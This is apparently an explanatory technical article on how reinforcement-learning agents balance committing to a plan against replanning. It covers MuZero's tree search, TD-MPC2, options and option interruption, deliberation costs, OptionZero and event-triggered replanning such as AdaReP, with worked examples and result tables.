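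Following the most-visited action at each level gives a plan, in this case right, left, right, but that path is only a summary of the tree. Its first step rests on three simulations, its second on two and its third on one, and the search never tried going right twice in a row. One more simulation with a poor result could change the end of the path without changing the recommended first action. The 0.80 for right is an average over everything the search tried after going right, not the value of that particular path. In Go, a further complication is that the opponent makes every second move on the path.

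The tree has no fixed planning horizon H either. After five simulations it is three steps deep on the right and two on the left, because the search goes deeper where the results are promising.

### One action, then a new search

The agent draws one action from the distribution, carries it out and observes what happens. The representation function turns the new observations into a new root, and the search starts again. The new search does not use the old prediction of what the action would lead to, so an error in the dynamics function can spoil one decision but does not carry over into the new root.

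In the 2019 design, the agent ran 800 simulations for each move in Go, chess and shogi, which took about a tenth of a second. In Atari it ran 50 simulations per search. It searched only on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action for all four, a convention from earlier Atari research. At 60 frames a second, the agent held each action for a fifteenth of a second without reacting to the screen. The execution length m is therefore 1 if a step means one search, or 4 if it means one frame. MuZero is a standard example of replanning at every step, but in Atari it still commits to short runs of open-loop action. A later variant, *OptionZero* (2025), adds learned multi-step options to the search itself.

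MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although only AlphaZero was given the rules. Across the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which learned without a model.

### How past searches end up in the network

The value at the end of each simulation does the job of the final cost in MPC. If a simulation goes l steps deep, the total it passes back to the root is

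r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹r_l + γˡv

with v as the learned value of the last state. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so without v nearly every simulation would return zero.

Training draws on stored games. Schrittwieser and colleagues run the model forward for five steps along the actions that the agent really took, and adjust the network so that its predictions at each step move closer to three targets:

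- For the reward, the target is the reward that the agent received.
- For the value, it is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's own estimate of the value at that point.
- For the policy, it is the visit distribution from the search.

In the puzzle, the prior at the root was 60% left and the search ended at 60% right. Training moves the prior towards the search result, so the next time the agent is in a similar position it favours right before running any simulations, and the search can use more of them further along that branch. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) explains this cycle, called expert iteration, in which search improves on the raw policy and the network learns to imitate the search. The network thus stores the results of earlier planning. Those results depend on the rewards used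 in training, so a change of goal may require retraining.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from the same games by searching old positions again with the newest network. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what the full agent used, it reached a median of 731% of the human score. The best earlier agent trained on that much data had reached 431%.

### How much the search adds when acting

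Searching before every action clearly still helps in Go, even though the network has absorbed so much planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained agent up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and longer searches made it much stronger. In these searches, its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect one.

In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at about 100 simulations. Beyond that they fell a little, perhaps because the learned model is less accurate there. The agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. That policy had learned from searches throughout training, so this result doesn't show that planning was useless in Atari.

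Hamrick and colleagues separated the two contributions. They used eight tasks: Ms. Pacman and Hero from Atari, a small Pac-Man-like maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control problems (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They then trained versions of MuZero that searched for some purposes and not for others. A score of 0% stands for an untrained network and 100% for full MuZero:

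| Variant | Search used for training targets | Search used to act during training | Search used to act in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, where it supplied better targets and led the agent into more useful situations. In a separate test that left out Go, searching when acting added 7.4 percentage points. Searching when acting helped strongly only in Acrobot and Go. The search used for training did not need to be deep, since looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

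More search could also hurt. With 625 simulations per action, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the standard agent. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator added only about 2 points at the median, so errors in the dynamics function were not the whole problem. When a breadth-first search, which examines actions without regard to the policy's priors, replaced MuZero's own, scores collapsed even with the real simulator. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the learned values are least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes, and that the priors normally steer the search away from those actions.

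*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in the model. Its predictions got worse the further a course of action departed from what the agent did when collecting its data, which limits how much a search can improve on the policy. However, the paper reports a larger benefit from search. In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, agents that searched did substantially better throughout training than the same agents choosing actions straight from the policy network, though He and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may be due to the value network. The benefit evidently varies a good deal from task to task, which a median over eight tasks does not show.

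Work from 2026 confirms the finding for Go and qualifies the one about training. Muppidi and colleagues gave an AlphaZero-style agent a perfect simulator on a 9×9 board and had versions with different search budgets play each other. The average score rose from 0.31 with 16 simulations to 0.51 with 32, 0.70 with 64 and 0.78 with 96. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained agents for five board games, including 9×9 Go, without any search during training. Their method was up to four times as efficient as existing ones. So although search supplied most of MuZero's learning signal, a different training method can apparently do without it.

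Muppidi and colleagues also considered games that keep moving while the agent searches. Their agent could run 32 simulations per frame, and during a longer search it played quick moves from its policy network. A four-frame search therefore meant three frames of these quick moves before the planned action. Longer searches improve each planned action but leave the agent with fewer of them. The best fixed search length was three frames in Pac-Man and real-time Tetris, but one frame in Snake. A small network that chose the length of each search beat the best fixed length by about 10% in Pac-Man, 11% in Snake and 65% in Tetris.

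### TD-MPC2 and Dreamer

MuZero's tree search suits games with a limited set of moves. A robot joint can take any torque in a continuous range, and TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for such problems, is closer to the MPC of the previous section. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. TD-MPC2 encodes the current observation as a hidden state and plans three steps ahead by repeated sampling, much like the cross-entropy method, with some of the first candidates drawn from a learned policy. A learned terminal value estimates the return after the third step. Unlike MuZero, TD-MPC2 produces a single plan of three actions, of which it executes the first and discards the other two.

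Besides limiting the effect of model error, the short horizon makes the right sequence easier to find by random sampling. Chang and colleagues imagine a task with ten possible actions at each step, where only one exact sequence succeeds. A thousand random samples have a 63% chance of including the right three-step sequence, but only a one in ten million chance of including the right ten-step sequence, even with a perfect model.

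They also tested the effect of search by removing it from TD-MPC2 and adding it to MR.Q, a similar agent that normally acts straight from its policy. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies to control, but made MR.Q worse on all 12. The two agents' models were about equally accurate. Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to the value function. They say that search collects the data, but the value function trains on the actions the policy would have chosen, so it overestimates actions it has had little training on, and the search then favors those actions. When they trained ten value functions and always used the lowest estimate, MR.Q with search beat MR.Q without it on three of four benchmarks and scored slightly lower on the fourth, the Control Suite.

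This is much the same fault that Hamrick and colleagues found in breadth-first search, but here it can be remedied. MuZero should be less prone to it, because its value targets come from play and from estimates that already include search. The result also suggests that when search at the moment of action helps only a little, the cause can be poor value estimates rather than a lack of room for improvement. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) offers some support from a different method, which briefly retrains a temporary copy of the policy on imagined experience before every action. On a simulated walking task, the method performed better as it used more computation for this retraining.

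Gao et al. distinguish such decision-time planning from background planning, in which the agent uses its model to improve a policy that it will reuse later. Dreamer, a family of agents that also learn a model, uses background planning. He et al. note that it uses model-generated data exclusively to compute its policy. When Dreamer acts, the policy network turns what the agent has observed into an action without a search. Like MuZero, it can change course at every step, but it leaves no tree or action sequence to inspect.

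## Options: following a chosen course until it ends

MPC and MuZero compare their alternatives again after every action or every few frames, while an agent that uses options compares them only when an option ends. This can make planning much faster, but an agent that already knows the correct values and can change course without penalty does at least as well by reconsidering at every step. Commitment can therefore improve behaviour only when the agent's value estimates are wrong or changing course carries a penalty, and the basic theory leaves out both.

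### The formal option and its model

An option consists of an initiation set I, which contains the states where it may start, a policy π and a termination condition β. The agent picks an available option, takes an action from π and observes the next state s′. The option then ends with probability β(s′) or continues with another action from π. When it ends, the agent uses a policy over options, μ, to pick the next one. For the delivery robot's option "drive to the station", β is 1 at the station and 0 at other crossings. A careful designer would also set β to 1 wherever π specifies no action, such as outside the mapped area.

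In this basic form, π and β depend only on the current state, so an option cannot have a time limit, such as ten minutes. Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose policy and termination depend on everything that has happened since the option began, which makes time limits possible.

To plan with options, the agent needs to predict their results without simulating every step. A multi-time model does this with two quantities. If option o starts in state s and lasts k steps, they are

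R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k]

P(s′ | s, o) = the sum over k of γᵏ × (probability that o ends in s′ after exactly k steps)

R is the expected reward while the option runs. P combines where the option ends with how long it takes, so it is smaller than an ordinary probability.

Suppose the robot reaches the station in three blocks with probability 0.8 and in five with probability 0.2, because a van sometimes blocks the way. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per block, three blocks cost 2.71 and five cost 4.10, so R is −2.99. P for the station is 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or 0.70. The value of the option is then

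Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, o) × V(s′)

If the station's value is −2, this comes to −4.39. The formula has the same form as the one for single actions, so a planner can compare a five-block drive with a single turn of the wheel.

### Decision points only where options end

A theorem by Sutton and colleagues links options to the earlier theory of semi-Markov decision processes, which are MDPs whose actions take varying amounts of time. For any MDP and any fixed set of options, if the agent chooses only among those options and follows each one to its end, the resulting decision process is semi-Markov.

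The proof is short. A semi-Markov process needs a set of states, a set of actions, an expected reward for each action in each state, and a joint distribution of the next state and the time taken to reach it. The options serve as the actions. Because an option's behaviour depends only on what has happened since it began, its starting state determines the expected reward and the joint distribution.

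The existing results on semi-Markov processes therefore apply to options, including the convergence of standard planning methods. But the theory treats each option as an indivisible action, so the agent can make a new decision only when an option ends.

The theorem also comes with a guarantee that, if the option models are correct, an agent that follows the best policy over its options achieves exactly the value it calculated. That value may be below the best possible one, because the options may not include the right behaviour. Sutton and colleagues contrast such an agent with planners that simplify a problem by merging states, which can fall short of their planned value even when their models are correct.

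### Planning room by room

The standard illustration is a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds two times in three and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other directions. Each room also has two options, one for each of its hallways, that take the agent to that hallway from anywhere in the room.

Sutton and colleagues planned with value iteration, which starts from a rough guess of every state's value and repeatedly improves it using the values of the states that can follow. They put the goal in a hallway and started all other values at zero. With single actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per pass, and after two passes most of the grid still had a value of zero. With the hallway options, the first pass covered the rooms next to the goal and the second covered the rest, which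 gave the planner a complete optimal policy.

The factor γᵏ partly explains this. A pass of value iteration with single actions is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, or 90% here. If every option lasts at least ten steps, the bound is γ¹⁰, or 35%. Each pass also took less computation in this example, because the planner considered two options in each cell instead of four actions.

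When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it reliably, so the planner also used single actions. Values spread one cell at a time for two passes, reached a hallway, and then spread room by room. By the fourth pass they were close to correct everywhere.

These results depend on someone having supplied good options and accurate models of them. The same models served for both goals, so the work of building them can be useful for many tasks, but poor options can make planning slower. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues proved in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) that choosing the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even their approximate methods take more computation than solving the original problem.

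### Dropping an option early

Option interruption adds decision points using values the agent has already computed. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with option o to its end, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s).

Suppose the robot is on its way to the station, which is four blocks away, and the customer's door is three blocks beyond it, so continuing is worth −7. At the next crossing, the option "drive to the market" becomes available for the first time. The market is two blocks away and the door is two blocks beyond it, so choosing again is worth −4. A fully committed robot drives on to the station anyway.

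The interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues covers options that can be ended early. Suppose an agent follows any policy μ over options, and the options are changed so that they may also end in states where Q(s, o), the value of continuing option o, is less than V(s), the value of choosing a new option according to μ. The agent's value is then at least as high as before in every state, and strictly higher in any state from which it has some chance of interrupting an option this way.

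The proof begins by allowing the new rule for only one option, after which the agent returns to its old behaviour. There are two cases:

1. The agent never reaches a state where it would interrupt. Nothing has changed, and it earns what it would have earned anyway.
2. The agent reaches such a state and stops. From there it receives V(s) instead of Q(s, o), which is more. In the example, it gets −4 instead of −7.

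So using the new rule for one option and then returning to the old behaviour never gives a lower value than following the old behaviour throughout. Repeating this argument for each later option shows that always using the new rule never gives a lower value either.

The argument assumes that the policy μ depends only on the current state, so that V(s) is the value of a fresh choice however the agent got there. The values must be correct, at least in the states where the agent interrupts. Switching must also carry no penalty, because neither Q nor V includes one. The theorem covers only switches that are better by the agent's own values, so it does not apply to an operator's stop signal.

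The theorem still holds if the agent interrupts in only some of the states where it could, so an agent that trusts its value estimates only in certain states can interrupt only there. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) proved a matching result in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* for agents that maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

### What interruption gains

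Sutton and colleagues tested interrupting options on a navigation task with seven landmarks. Each option moved the agent in a straight line to one landmark and could be used only within a certain distance of it. The best route that followed every option to its end took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turned towards the next landmark as soon as doing so had a higher value than continuing. This cut the corners and shortened the route to 474 steps. The best route using single movements in any direction took 425 steps. Interruption therefore removed 126 of the 175 steps that following every option to its end had added, without any new planning.

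In another task, the agent had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brought the mass to rest at position 1, and another could take it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. An agent that followed each controller until it ended had to slow the mass almost to a stop at position 1 before speeding it up again, and took over 200 steps. The interrupting agent switched controllers while the mass was still moving and finished in 121 steps.

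In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues used a larger problem, in which a plane must observe several sites and return before it runs out of fuel. Clouds come and go at random, and the plane earns nothing for a site that is cloudy when it arrives. The problem has about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action when described in single movements, but the planner had to consider only 874,800 when it used options for flying to each site.

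They compared three agents over 100 simulated missions. The interrupting agent did best, followed by the agent that carried out every option to its end. The third agent, a planner, did worst. It searched for the best complete tour on the assumption that the weather would stay the same, and planned again whenever the weather changed. The committed agent had fewer chances to change course than the planner, but its values took account of how often the weather changes. The planner's model left this out, and frequent replanning did not make up for the omission.

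### Choosing again at every step

In the extreme case of interruption, the agent chooses the option with the highest value at every step. It may then never follow an option for more than one step, but the options still determine its behaviour because it compares their values. "Drive to the station" has a value of −7 because the robot calculated what would happen if it drove all the way there. Like the plan tail in MPC, the unexecuted part of the option influences which action the agent takes now.

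An agent that interrupts its options usually does better than it predicted, because its values assume that it will follow each option to its end. It can then recalculate its values for the shortened options, which may reveal more places to interrupt. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014) proved in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options* that alternating between interrupting and recalculating converges to the best result obtainable by changing only where the original options end.

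Interruption can help even when the options are useless as designed. In one test, an agent managing a warehouse had an option to keep it full and an option to order nothing, and neither ever ended. Following the first forever meant paying for constant small orders, and following the second meant running out of stock. By interrupting one option to switch to the other, the agent followed a sensible rule for when to reorder.

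Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, raising the termination probability β in any state never lowers the value of the final solution. On this measure, setting β to 1 in every state is optimal, and options that last several steps can at best match it.

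### Charging for a change of course

One reason to commit is that deciding takes time and computation. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) represent this as a deliberation cost η, a penalty the agent receives whenever it ends an option. They assume that following an option takes almost no computation, because its policy is already available.

If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its expected discounted duration is d = 1/(1 − γκ), and the penalty per step is η/d. With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that always ends after one step and about η/9 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

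With this charge, the agent should interrupt an option only when V(s) − Q(s, o) is greater than η. For example, if continuing is worth 10 and choosing again is worth 10.3, the agent should continue when η is 0.5.

Mankowitz and colleagues use a similar margin that can shrink as an option runs, so that an option is hardest to interrupt when it has just begun. They illustrate it with a city planner deciding where buses should stop. Unrestricted interruption put stops in many places, while a small constant penalty of 0.05 gave an equally good route with fewer stops. But in the warehouse, larger penalties made the options last longer and worsened the solution.

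### When agents learn where options end

A deliberation cost makes a large difference when the agent has to learn β, the probability that an option terminates. Harb and colleagues used option-critic, which learns the policies and termination conditions of options together from reward and raises β wherever choosing again looks better than continuing. In four Atari games without a deliberation cost, β soon rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step.

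With a cost, the options lasted longer. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, they ended mostly at intersections, where the agent has a real choice to make. The scores also changed, here in the version that counts only the immediate cost of each switch:

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
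| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost helped in every game, and a larger one did less well. In another version, which also counted future switching costs, the scores varied erratically with η, and one setting scored zero in Hero. A standard agent without options had higher published scores than any in the table for three of the four games, although its evaluation differed slightly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents need an incentive to keep following an option than that options improve play.

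*When Do Options Help?* (2026) explains the collapse. Option-critic compares the current option with the best one available in that state. The current option can at most equal the best, so the learning rule can raise the termination probability β but never lower it. The paper concludes that a termination condition trained only to maximise reward cannot help. If the agent uses the same value estimates to choose options and to end them, it behaves as if it chose again at every step. If it adds a bonus for uncertain options when choosing but ignores it when deciding whether to stop, its losses can grow in proportion to time. They grow more slowly if the agent chooses again at every step.

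The effect of a fixed penalty for ending an option depends on its size relative to the values the agent has learned, and Harb and colleagues found that the same penalty η reduced terminations by different amounts in different games. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, calculate the penalty from the learned values instead. It equals the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. An agent with perfect values would have no reason to leave an option in states where the penalty is above zero, but the penalty makes the learning rule lower the termination probability β there. The agent can't learn the size of the penalty from reward alone, because any penalty reduces the total reward and the best choice would always be zero.

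In a four-rooms task, they compared how long the options lasted with how quickly the trained agents reached the goal:

| Cost of ending an option | Mean option length | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Falls as the option continues | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Gap to the best alternative | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The longest options gave by far the slowest trips, so sticking with an option is not valuable in itself. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on ranking the options correctly, and the old rankings can remain for a while after the task changes.

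A later method, *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan and others, 2019), leaves reward out of the termination condition and instead learns to end options in predictable places. It minimises the entropy of the state where an option ends, according to *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020). That entropy is zero if an option always ends at the same doorway, and two bits if it is equally likely to end in any of four places. This method kept options from all converging on the same policy, even though their policies were trained on the same reward.

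### Exploring and learning over longer stretches

Commitment also helps an agent that doesn't yet know where the rewards are. An agent that picks a random direction at every step mostly retraces its own path. After 100 steps on an open grid, it is typically √100, or 10 cells, from the start. If it holds each random direction for ten steps, it is typically 10 × √10, or about 32 cells, away. In the four-rooms task, Sutton and colleagues found that agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner even on their first attempt, before they had learned any useful values. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents restricted to hallway options did worse in the long run.

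Longer options can also speed up learning, because news of a reward travels back across many steps at once. This creates a conflict with the result that more frequent termination gives a better final solution. Harutyunyan and colleagues resolve it by using two termination conditions. The agent follows its options with one condition, ζ, which makes them long, and learns the values it would have under another, β, which ends them sooner. When the agent arrives in state s′, its estimate of the future is

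(1 − β(s′)) × Q(s′, o) + β(s′) × V(s′)

even if the option is in fact still running. (The full method, called Q(β), also corrects for the difference between the two conditions over later steps.)

They tested Q(β) on a grid with penalties along the edges and four options, each of which ran all the way to one edge. An agent that followed these options to the end could reach the goal in the fewest possible steps but had to take the penalties. Q(β) was the only method tested that learned to turn before the edge, even though it gathered its experience with the full-length options. In a harder task, steering a ball around obstacles, long options again sped up learning. An intermediate β did best overall, although β = 1 was slightly ahead by the end of training. A simpler method that learned with full-length options and shortened them only when tested did about as well on this task.

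Harutyunyan and colleagues note that an agent that makes more decisions while learning has more chances to make a mistake. Their proof that frequent termination is best applies to the solution the agent would reach with correct values, not to its behaviour while it is still learning.

### Dithering between options

An agent with inaccurate values may keep switching between courses of action for no good reason. For example, a robot might be in the middle of a corridor with an exit five steps away in each direction, either of which will do. If the errors in its estimates are much larger than the real difference between the two directions, and a new error appears at every step, the robot in effect picks a direction at random each time it moves. It then takes 25 steps on average to get out, while a robot that picks an exit at random and commits to it takes five.

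Requiring a margin before switching reduces this problem. Harb and colleagues point out that η can be read as an allowance for errors in the value estimates as well as a deliberation cost. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, an apparent advantage of more than 2ε must be real. An agent that interrupts only when the gap exceeds 2ε therefore meets the condition of the interruption theorem, and its interruptions cannot lower its value. It will miss some worthwhile switches, but the guarantee does not depend on making them all.

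Rough value estimates are sometimes good enough without a margin. In preliminary tests by Sutton, Singh and their co-authors on the mission-planning task, a plane that interrupted its options using crudely learned values did almost as well as one that used exact values.

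## How much of a plan to execute before replanning

An agent that plans ahead must choose the unit it plans in, which can be a single action or a whole option, and how much of the plan to execute before choosing again. With either unit, it can replan after every action or commit for longer. The two choices are easy to confuse because MuZero plans in single actions and executes one before replanning, while the basic options agent plans in options and follows each to its end.

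### Two choices, four combinations

In *From proprioception to long-horizon planning in novel environments*, Gothoskar, Lázaro-Gredilla and George (2020) built a controller for a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. The robot first learns four behaviours, one for walking in each compass direction, and a model of where each behaviour takes it over a set number of steps. To reach a target, the controller draws random sequences of behaviours, predicts where each sequence would end and picks the one that ends closest to the target. It then executes only one step of the first behaviour before planning again.

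The large units make the search easier. With four behaviours there are only 64 possible sequences of three, whereas a planner controlling the joints directly would have to search over continuous torques for every joint at every step. The behaviours' effects are also easier to predict over a longer stretch, because one step of a walking gait may go almost anywhere while a dozen steps reliably carry the robot forward. The planner has both advantages even if the robot can abandon a behaviour partway through.

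Conversely, LeWorldModel, a 2026 system with a learned model, plans in single actions but executes its whole five-step plan before planning again, according to *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *OptionZero*, the variant of MuZero with learned options, uses the fourth combination, planning in options and executing them whole.

| | Executes one action, then chooses again | Executes several actions, then chooses again |
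|---|---|---|
| Plans in single actions | MuZero, TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
| Plans in options or similar behaviours | The Ant controller of Gothoskar and colleagues | *OptionZero* |

### Searching over options and executing them whole

The options in *OptionZero* are fixed sequences of actions, which the agent carries out without searching again. This makes them closer to action chunks than to the closed-loop options of Sutton and colleagues, although a tree search decides when to use them.

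The network proposes at most one option in each state. It takes the most likely action at each step and extends the sequence for as long as the combined probability stays above one half. If the most likely action always has a probability of 0.8, the option is three actions long, because three in a row have a combined probability of 0.512 and four have 0.41. If no action has a probability above one half, the network proposes no option. The agent can therefore commit only to sequences that it would probably have chosen one action at a time.

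The search first selects an action using MuZero's usual score. If that action is also the first step of the proposed option, a second comparison determines whether to take it alone or take the whole option. The dynamics network directly predicts the state at the end of an option, so the search can reach further ahead with the same number of simulations. The average depth of the search tree rose from 14.5 steps without options to 20.7 with options of up to three actions and 24.9 with options of up to six.

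The experiments covered 26 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

| Longest option allowed | Mean score | Median score | Average executed length | Games with a lower score than without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 922.72% | 328.40% | 1 | |
| 3 actions | 1,054.30% | 391.69% | 1.69 | 6 |
| 6 actions | 1,025.56% | 329.77% | 2.03 | 9 |

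Options of up to three actions raised the mean score by 131.58 percentage points, about 14% of the original score. Options of up to six actions raised the mean by less and barely raised the median.

Both versions scored lower than the agent without options in Bank Heist, Boxing, Gopher, Krull, Pong and Private Eye, and the six-action version also scored lower in Battle Zone, Breakout and Road Runner. Some of these differences are small, but in Bank Heist the score fell from 1,098 without options to 950 with three actions and 907 with six. The paper suggests that the dynamics network had difficulty learning the results of so many different sequences. In Road Runner, the score rose from 26,971 without options to 32,787 with three actions, then dropped to 21,700 with six.

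Single actions made up 62% of the agent's choices in the three-action version and 69% in the six-action version. About three quarters of the options repeated one action, such as moving up in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. Each action lasts four frames, so a six-action option commits the agent for 24 frames, or 0.4 seconds at 60 frames a second.

We cannot tell from these scores whether searching over options or executing them whole helped. Options let the agent search deeper, and executing them whole made its behaviour steadier and its searches less frequent. Testing an agent that searched over the same options but, like the Ant controller, executed only the first action would separate the two effects.

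### Bold and cautious agents

The question of how long to keep to a plan is much older than these systems. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied it in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes before they disappear. Holes keep appearing and disappearing while the agent plans.

Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. The cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because the bold ones kept pursuing goals that had disappeared. Commitment helps here because planning takes time, which is also why it helps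 when there is a deliberation cost.

They also tried agents that kept to their plans until something relevant happened, such as the target hole vanishing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than agents that finished every plan. Their execution length m is not fixed, since it depends on events.

### Replanning when execution drifts from the plan

Control engineers call the same idea event-triggered control: the controller recomputes when some measured quantity crosses a threshold. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, apply it to planners that use a neural network as their model. Each replan by such a planner can take thousands of calls to the network, so skipping replans saves a good deal of computation. AdaReP leaves the model and the planner as they are and adds a rule for when to use them:

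1. Execute the next action of the stored plan and observe the new state.
2. Measure the deviation d, the distance between the observed state and the one the plan predicted for this moment.
3. Estimate the local sensitivity S by dividing the distance the state just moved by the size of the action.
4. Compute a tolerance ε from recent averages of d and S.
5. Replan if d is greater than ε or the stored plan has run out. Otherwise carry on.

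The tolerance is

ε = ε₀ × exp(−a × average d) × exp(−b × average S)

where ε₀ is the largest tolerance allowed and a and b are positive constants. It shrinks when the plan has been going wrong and when small actions have large effects.

Suppose a robot is pushing a door open, with ε₀ = 0.5 and a = b = 1, and both the current deviation and its recent average are 0.1. Far from the hinge, the sensitivity might be 0.2, which gives a tolerance of 0.37, so the robot keeps its plan. Near the hinge, a small push swings the door a long way. If the sensitivity there is 2, the tolerance falls to 0.06, and the same deviation makes the robot replan.

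### Why a stale plan can be so costly

Cheng and colleagues derived the rule from bounds on regret, which is the controller's total cost minus the lowest cost that anyone could have achieved with perfect foresight. For a controller that replans every m steps, the regret is at most of the order of

√(m Λ² C E) + m Λ² E

where C is the cost with perfect foresight and E is the total prediction error over the stretches in which the controller reuses old plans. Λ measures how much the true system can amplify an error before the next replan. Each step has its own sensitivity, the factor by which that step can enlarge a small difference in state or action, and Λ is the largest product of these factors over any run of up to m consecutive steps.

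The product makes the bound grow fast. If every step can multiply an error by 1.5, Λ is 1.5 when m = 1 and about 5.1 when m = 4. The factor mΛ² rises from 2.25 to about 103, so for the same E the second term becomes 46 times as large. The penalty can grow exponentially with the execution length when sensitivities are above 1, but not when they are below 1. If every step shrinks errors to 0.8 of their size, Λ stays at 0.8 for any m, and mΛ² only quadruples between m = 1 and m = 4.

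A fixed tolerance ε avoids the long product, because the controller replans once the deviation exceeds ε. But over T steps, the bound still contains a term L²(εE + ε²T), where L is the largest sensitivity of any single step. The ε²T part remains even if the predictions are good, since the rule permits a small deviation at every step. A tolerance strict enough for the hinge would also cause needless replanning everywhere else. AdaReP's rule therefore shrinks ε exponentially as S and d rise, which limits both parts.

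The guarantee for AdaReP assumes that the trajectory stays close to the ideal one and that the measured d and S track the true prediction error and sensitivity, which the controller cannot observe. The proof is for an idealised rule that omits the averaging. These results are all upper bounds on the harm from following an old plan, and in this theory the only benefit of keeping a plan is the computation it saves.

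### What AdaReP saves

On 30 simulated control tasks with TD-MPC2 as the planner, AdaReP made 54.5% fewer calls to the model than replanning at every step and took about half the time, with nearly the same average score. Cheng and colleagues also tested it with two video-prediction models on simulated desk tasks, where they tuned every method to stay within two percentage points of the success rate of replanning at every step. AdaReP made 59.2% fewer calls with one model and 34.9% fewer with the other.

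Cheng and colleagues also used a real robot arm to open a door and move a T-shaped block. AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials and replanning at every step succeeded in 34, but AdaReP made over 80% fewer calls to the model. Opening the door to 90 degrees took 14,000 calls with AdaReP and 159,000 with replanning at every step. Fifty trials are too few to show that either method is more reliable, and Cheng and colleagues present the counts as descriptive. The trials do show that most of the replans were unnecessary for these tasks.

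The trigger works well only if the signal it monitors is reliable. When Cheng and colleagues blurred the predicted images or added noise to them, the deviation rose even though the underlying state predictions were accurate, so AdaReP replanned needlessly and lost much of its advantage.

### Replanning more often or searching harder

Skipping a replan also skips a search, which may have helped even without new observations. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of searching again from that of new observations in a simulation where a small round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a goal position. They trained ten versions of a learned model and tested each on the same 64 tasks of 35 steps. Every plan covered six freely chosen actions and came from two rounds of sampling, much like the cross-entropy method. They also ran the planner with the simulator in place of the learned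 model, which made the predictions exact.

| Steps between replans | Tasks solved with the learned model (average of 64) | Tasks solved with exact predictions (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 60 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 51 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 43 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 42 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 24 |

Replanning at every step solved twice as many tasks as replanning every fourth step, and it did better with all ten models. Correcting the model's mistakes doesn't fully explain this advantage, because even in the second column, where the model made no mistakes, the planner solved 18 fewer tasks when it replanned every fourth step.

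Replanning in this system also moves the six-action horizon forward and continues the earlier search, since the rest of the old plan is among the candidates for the new one. A controller that replans at every step runs four searches in the time the slower one runs one.

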